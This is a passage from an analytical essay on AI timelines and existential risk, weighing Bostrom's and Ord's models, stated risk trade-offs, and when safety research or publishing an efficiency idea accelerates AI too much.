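Bostrom replied that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, or as his own view all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that it helps to study the parts separately. He argued that concern for children favours waiting while concern for elderly parents favours hurrying, so the two roughly cancel. He agreed that people want the world not to end, but thought this belonged in the analysis of existential risk that he had set aside. This is a large concession, because people alive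 today are the ones who want humanity to continue.

Another commenter, habryka, objected that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. He pointed out that governments plan for nuclear waste over centuries. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future ones, so a person-affecting view describes their behaviour better than one that weighs all possible people equally. habryka agreed that people don't care equally about future generations, but said this was very different from not caring about extinction.

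A little concern for the future is enough to change the results. One commenter reran the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a 20% risk that falls 10% a year, the wait before launch rises from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy drops from 1,120 to 1,008 years, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to about 6%. For people willing to give up half of their life expectancy, the wait is at least 28 years in every case the commenter examined.

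The same commenter asked readers to compare a 97% chance that everyone dies with the certain death of a random 97% of people. The go/no-go model treats the two as equal because each person has the same chance of surviving. Most people would find the certain deaths horrifying, but the 97% chance that everyone dies is worse for anyone who cares about future generations, because it would probably leave no survivors to have descendants. Bostrom replied that his 97% was only the point below which launching raises life expectancy, not a risk he meant to call acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, even when the outcomes are the same.

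The basic model does not imply waiting forever. It sets a level of risk at which to launch, and each year of safety progress brings the actual risk closer to that level. The commenter had also thought the wait might never end, because anyone who reran the model after a year would again get a wait of three more years. Bostrom does see a danger of endless postponement in practice, if those in charge always value the present too much or always belong to a group that loses little by waiting.

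Other commenters questioned the options Bostrom compared, pointing out that people could live longer through medical research that doesn't need superintelligence, or could have their brains preserved in the hope of later revival. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would make it better to wait. In his five-year scenario with an initial risk of 50%, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years if deaths before the launch fall to the level he expects after it. Another commenter worried about outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. Including those outcomes would lower the acceptable risk, and could make a launch bad even if it killed nobody.

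### Does the end date move too?

The result is very different if we count everyone who will ever live. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord represents how well things are going over time as a curve, v(t). The value of the future is the area under this curve from now until humanity's end at time τ, which equals the curve's average height multiplied by τ. Ord doesn't discount later years merely for being later, so a future that lasts a thousand times as long is worth a thousand times as much, other things being equal.

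In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord asks what happens if all progress, including in technology, institutions and moral norms, arrives a year early. The answer depends on what ends humanity. If the cause is external, such as an asteroid or the death of the sun, the end date stays the same. Humanity then has one less year at today's quality of life and one more at the final quality, which may be much higher.

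But progress itself might end humanity, for instance through an invention that inevitably leads to extinction soon afterwards. If everything happens a year earlier, so do that invention and the extinction. People still reach each improvement sooner, but over the whole of history they lose one year at today's quality of life and get nothing in return. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better.

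For a short advance Δ, with v₀ as today's value per year and v_τ as the value per year at the end, the change in total value is approximately

| What happens to the end date | Change in value |
|---|---|
| It stays the same | Δ × (v_τ − v₀) |
| It moves earlier by Δ | −Δ × v₀ |
| It moves earlier by a share e of Δ | Δ × ((1 − e) × v_τ − v₀) |

The last row covers the cases in between, which Ord suggests studying. If life at the end is ten times as good as now, advancing progress is worthwhile unless it makes the end come earlier by more than 90% of the advance. If life at the end is twice as good, the limit is 50%.

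Ord doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely, and he says he is not arguing against progress. He thinks economists have missed the problem because they usually assume an endless future or discount later years so heavily that the end hardly counts. He finds protection from natural disasters a weak defence of progress so far, because natural extinction risk is small and human technology seems to have added larger risks. Similarly, the background risk in Binder's rule is a reason to hurry only if superintelligence would remove it.

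Bringing an AI idea forward also differs from Ord's thought experiment, because it advances one technology and leaves laws and moral norms roughly where they were. Ord treats this as a separate kind of change and makes no general claim that it is good or bad. But if advancing everything together would do harm, and advancing moral or institutional progress would do good, then advancing everything except that progress must do even more harm.

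His framework also limits how much extra risk an earlier date could justify. Suppose humanity will otherwise last a million years, roughly the lifespan of a typical species, and the final year is about as good as the average one. Even if the end date stays fixed, bringing all progress forward by a year adds at most a millionth of the future's value. That would justify at most a one-in-a-million increase in the risk of immediate extinction. For someone who counts only people alive today, the limit can be a percentage point or more.

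### The exchange rates people have stated

Participants in these debates sometimes state how much existential risk they would trade for a year. The figure could be either the extra risk a person would accept to have the benefits of AI a year sooner (*a*) or the risk that a year's delay would actually remove (*r*). Values mostly determine *a*, while *r* depends on facts about safety research and on how people would use the time. A year's delay is worthwhile if *r* is larger than *a*.

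In the chain-of-conversions formula, a corresponds to b and r corresponds to s × v, if both are measured as a change in existential risk over the same length of time.

Most of the stated rates come from one online exchange about delaying AI:

| Rate per year | What it describes | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | One participant's overall trade-off | Delay leaves time for wars, pandemics or political changes that could make AI development more dangerous |
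| 0.01% | Another participant's guess at what society would endorse | A government faces a known extinction risk and gains only a year of earlier benefits |
| 0.002% | The first participant's trade-off without outside shocks | The only cost of delay is that people die in the meantime |

The first and last figures come from the same participant and don't conflict. The 0.1% applies to a world where at least the United States is already acting strongly against the danger and has delayed AI by many years. The participant put the chance of a serious shock at around 1% a year. If such a shock would raise the total risk by ten percentage points, a year's delay would add 0.1 points through shocks alone. So most of the 0.1% reflects the risk of waiting, and very little of it is extra risk accepted in exchange for earlier benefits.

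About 0.7% of the world's people die each year, which is 350 times the added risk of 0.002% that the participant would accept to save them. This implies that the participant considers losing humanity's future about 350 times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive.

A third participant thought common-sense values were closer to 1%, since societies spend far more on healthcare than on preventing extinction. The first replied that people also spend very little on preventing ageing, and care more about their children living full lives than about old people living to 130. Spending is a poor guide to how much people value preventing extinction or ageing, because it also depends on what they believe money can achieve.

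A critic of the 1% rate argued that anyone who followed it consistently would probably cause human extinction within a century. Taking a new 1% risk every year does give a 63% chance of extinction over 100 years. The argument is weaker against a single launch that ends the danger, because nobody would have to take the risk again.

An acceptable rate of risk per year is also different from the total risk at which someone would launch. One commenter guessed that people who care most about the distant future would wait until the total was below one in ten billion, the average person would want it below 1%, and someone who counts only existing people might accept 10%.

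### How much risk would a delay remove?

The participants disagreed even more about r. The first thought a well-timed pause of five years or less could halve the risk. Halving a 20% risk over five years would remove an average of two percentage points a year, which is 20 times the 0.1% rate and 1,000 times the 0.002% rate. The participant who favoured 1% doubted that even a long, well-timed delay would reduce the risk by more than a tiny amount. Someone who thinks r is tiny can value the future highly and still oppose a delay.

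An accidental advance of a few months probably has a smaller r than a planned pause of the same length, because organisers would time the pause for the months when safety work is most useful.

Publication norms, the customs about which research results to publish, provide another rough estimate. One guess is that they might change the speed of capabilities research by 10% and the risk of extinction by 0.1% to 1%. If stricter norms slow progress by 10% and lower the risk by 0.1 to 1 percentage points, a threshold two years away arrives 2.7 months later, which implies an r of about 0.5 to 4.5 points a year. For a threshold ten years away, the same slowdown causes a delay of just over a year, and r is about 0.1 to 0.9. These figures are too high if secrecy also lowers the risk in other ways, such as by keeping dangerous methods from careless developers.

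The next table combines the accepted rates with three illustrative levels of risk. Each entry is a − r, the net effect of AI arriving one year early, in percentage points of existential risk. A positive number means early arrival is good on balance for someone with those values. In the first two rows, a varies with the launch risk because people gain longer lives only if the launch succeeds.

| Values | Risk 5%, falling 1% a year | Risk 20%, falling 5% a year | Risk 50%, falling 10% a year |
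|---|---|---|---|
| Existing people only, 2.5% dying each year as in Bostrom's basic model | +2.3 | +0.9 | −3.8 |
| Existing people only, 0.75% dying each year as now | +0.6 | −0.5 | −4.7 |
| Accepts 0.1% for a year | +0.05 | −0.9 | −4.9 |
| Accepts 0.002% for a year | −0.05 | −1.0 | −5.0 |

In the right-hand column, everybody agrees that an early arrival does harm, and their estimates of the harm are fairly close. Values matter most when the risk is low or safety research is making little progress. In the middle column, the result depends on the death rate. With a launch risk of 20% that falls 5% a year, somebody who cares only about people alive today should welcome an earlier date if 2.5% of them die each year, but not if 0.75% do.

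## A full calculation for one advance

The effect of finding the 1.5-fold efficiency idea three months early depends first on how fast AI is progressing. Two sets of growth rates cover much of the published range.

In the fast set, training compute grows fivefold a year, the rate on Epoch AI's November dashboard, and efficiency grows tenfold a year, the best guess in a personal essay from Epoch AI's newsletter. The conservative set uses the annual rates in *From AGI to ASI*, 3.75-fold for compute and threefold for efficiency. The idea is worth 1.24 months of progress at the fast rates and two months at the conservative ones.

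### How far the field moves

| How the idea affects later progress | Gain at fast rates | Gain at conservative rates |
|---|---|---|
| Later ideas don't depend on it, and the threshold is equally likely at any point in the next three years | 3 days | 5 days |
| AI systems do the research, so better software speeds up later work | 4 days | 7 days |
| All later algorithms come three months early, but chips arrive on schedule | 54 days at first, 13 after two years | 41 days at first, 10 after two years |
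| Every later step depends on it | 91 days | 91 days |

The first row multiplies the three months by the idea's value and divides by 36 months. In the second row, improved AI researchers preserve 5–8% of the advance. The third row takes the algorithms' share of total growth and halves the lead each year, as happens when research effort quadruples every year and λ is 0.5. In the last row, the whole advance carries over.

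Slower growth raises the first row but lowers the third, which depends on how growth divides between algorithms and compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency grew about 2.1-fold a year, for a total of 3,360-fold, compared with 22,000-fold in an earlier estimate. With fivefold growth in compute, total growth is nearly the same as in the conservative set, but the third row would start at 29 days instead of 41. The two- to sixfold range for efficiency growth in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 27 to 48 days.

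Slower growth in computing power would make the lead last longer. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. If growth in training compute and research effort both slowed to that rate, the lead in the third row would still be 26 days after two years, twice the figure in the table.

These gains should not be added together, because the rows rest on different assumptions about what happens after the idea arrives. In the first row, later research goes on exactly as before, and in the last, none of it could have started without the idea. The third row also describes a much bigger event than one early idea.

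Someone who is unsure which row is right can average the rows, weighting each by its probability. For example, the probabilities might be 50% for the first row, 40% for AI-driven research, 8% for the lead in all algorithms (using the figure after two years) and 2% for the critical path. The average gain at the fast rates is then about six days. Nearly a third of that comes from the 2% chance that everything later depends on the idea.

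Six days may be too high. Christiano estimated in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks, and an ordinary efficiency idea should matter much less. The first two rows are more plausible for the running example alone. But the average is a better basis for a decision, because a group that has just found an idea can't be sure it is ordinary.

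### From days to risk

If every day of earlier arrival removes a day of preparation, then AI arriving six days early means losing six days of preparation. The loss would be three days if half of the preparation moved forward along with AI, as some safety experiments would.

Now suppose that each year of lost preparation adds one percentage point to the risk of an existential catastrophe. This is what a year's delay removes when the risk is 20% and falls 5% a year, the middle case in the previous section. The added risk is then:

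| Gain | Added risk in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 3 days (independent idea) | 0.009 |
| 4 days (AI-driven research) | 0.01 |
| 6 days (weighted average) | 0.016 |
| 10 days (all algorithms early, after two years, conservative rates) | 0.03 |
| 91 days (critical path) | 0.25 |

Giving more weight to late months can raise or lower these figures. Suppose the value of a month's preparation rises steadily until a month just before the threshold is worth twice a month today. If the threshold falls within the three-month lead, the lost days come from the most valuable period, so the estimated loss doubles.

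If the threshold is two years away, the extra weight on later days helps offset the days lost. Under AI-driven research, safety researchers lose about 38 days with today's models and regain 34 around three months later, when each day is worth an eighth more, so the loss and gain cancel. If all algorithms come early, they lose 54 days now and regain 41 over the next two years. Each regained day is worth about 1.4 times as much, so there is no net loss in that case either. The critical-path idea is the only case in which they regain no days.

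The next table starts from the weighted average and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Lower case | Added risk | Higher case | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk added by a year of lost preparation (1 point) | 0.1 points | 0.002 | 4.5 points | 0.074 |
| Wait for a replacement (3 months) | 18 days | 0.003 | 4.4 months | 0.024 |
| Value of late months (same as now) | Double, threshold two years away | About 0 | Double, all lost days at the end | 0.033 |
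| Chance that the idea is on the critical path (2%) | 0% | 0.012 | 10% | 0.036 |
| Growth rates (fast) | Fast | 0.016 | Conservative | 0.022 |

The first input has by far the widest range. Its two values differ 45-fold and come from the rough guess about publication norms in the previous section. The 18-day wait assumes that AI helps every rival find the idea five times as fast, and the 4.4-month figure allows for a small chance that the idea is obscure.

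Growth rates matter least, although we have the most data on them. More precise estimates of compute or algorithmic progress would therefore do little to settle whether the early idea was harmful. Knowing whether later work depends on the idea would help much more, since the top and bottom rows of the first table differ about thirtyfold.

### How much safety benefit would make up for it?

Suppose the group found the idea while doing safety research. A simple rule for judging the whole project is

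net value = safety progress − X × acceleration

X is the harm done by each year of acceleration, or *r* − *a* in the notation of the previous section. The project breaks even when its safety benefit equals X times the acceleration.

For someone who cares mainly about the long-term future, X is close to 1 percentage point a year in the middle case, so the project has to lower existential risk by 0.016 percentage points to make up for six days of acceleration, or about 1/1,200 of a 20% risk. For someone who counts only people alive today, X is about 0.5 if 0.75% of them die each year, and the required reduction is half as large. If the death rate is instead 2.5%, as in Bostrom's basic model, X is negative and the acceleration is itself a benefit.

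Few researchers could say whether their work lowers existential risk by 0.016 points. They may find it easier to compare their work with the progress of the safety field as a whole. A commenter on Conjecture's post guessed that speeding up AI by a month does about ten times as much harm as speeding up safety research by a month does good, because safety research is only one of perhaps ten similarly important ways the world prepares. If that is right, speeding up AI by six days would cancel 60 days of work by the entire safety field, or about 160 person-years if the field had 1,000 researchers.

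The same commenter nevertheless concluded that side effects are a minor cost of safety research. The argument multiplies three numbers:

cost as a share of safety value = A × B × C

A is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers, between 1% and 10%. B is how much they speed up capabilities compared with how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly, about 10%. C is the factor of ten just described. The product is 1–10%. The commenter's estimate was nearer 1%, because research is well under a third of what shortens timelines once compute and experience with products are counted.

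The two results are compatible because the running example has a much larger effect than a typical by-product. If A × B is between 0.1% and 1%, the whole safety field brings AI forward by 0.4 to 4 days a year. One 1.5-fold idea found three months early brings AI forward by as much as the field would in 1.5 to 16 years.

This also offers a way to check B, which the commenter considered the main point of dispute. Many people in the safety community seemed to put it around 100%, or even 1,000% for good alignment work. One idea like the running example every year from safety researchers would alone make B 16% if they are a tenth of the field, and 160% if they are a hundredth. Counting such ideas would be difficult, but more informative than comparing intuitions about B.

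*Dual-useness is a ratio* recommends judging research by its ratio of acceleration to alignment progress, which is better than labelling each project as safety or capabilities. For a yes-or-no decision, the ratio and the subtraction rule give the same answer as long as X sets the cut-off, but they can rank projects differently. A project with one unit of safety progress and no acceleration has a perfect ratio, but a project with ten units of safety progress and one of acceleration has a higher net value whenever X, in the same units, is below nine.

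Conjecture wants an overwhelming case for any deliberate acceleration, so breaking even would not be enough. Its reasons are that money and prestige reward capabilities research and that a single group can go ahead without anyone else's agreement. A commenter who had worked on alignment at DeepMind replied that the social pressure there mostly favoured safety. Either way, the estimates above are so rough that requiring a benefit several times the break-even level seems sensible.

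### Two decisions about publishing

Suppose a safety group develops a better way to monitor AI systems for hidden aims. Other researchers can't reproduce it without a training trick that improves efficiency by 5%, and AI companies would find the trick within a week anyway. With the same weights as before, publishing brings AI forward by about six hours, mostly because of the small chance that the trick is on the critical path. At ten to one, this is as bad as losing two and a half days of the safety field's progress.

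If the monitoring method makes the field 5% more productive for a year, it adds 18 days of safety progress, about seven times the loss from publishing. Publishing looks clearly worthwhile, even if the group requires three times the break-even benefit. The uncertain figure of one percentage point a year doesn't affect this result, because the benefit and the loss are both measured in days of safety progress.

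Suppose the group has no monitoring method, only the running example's 1.5-fold idea, and wants to publish it because cheaper training would help safety researchers too. Those researchers could run one and a half times as many experiments for three months. If extra experiments help only as much as extra spending does in Cook and Corlouer's model, research speeds up by 13%, which gains 12 days. Better models to study might add two weeks. The total gain is under four weeks, while the loss is 60 days.

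The group could defend publishing if it thought a month of acceleration was only about four times as bad as a month of safety progress is good. It could also share the method privately with other safety researchers, who would gain the 12 days from cheaper experiments. That would avoid most of the 60-day loss as long as nobody leaked the idea.
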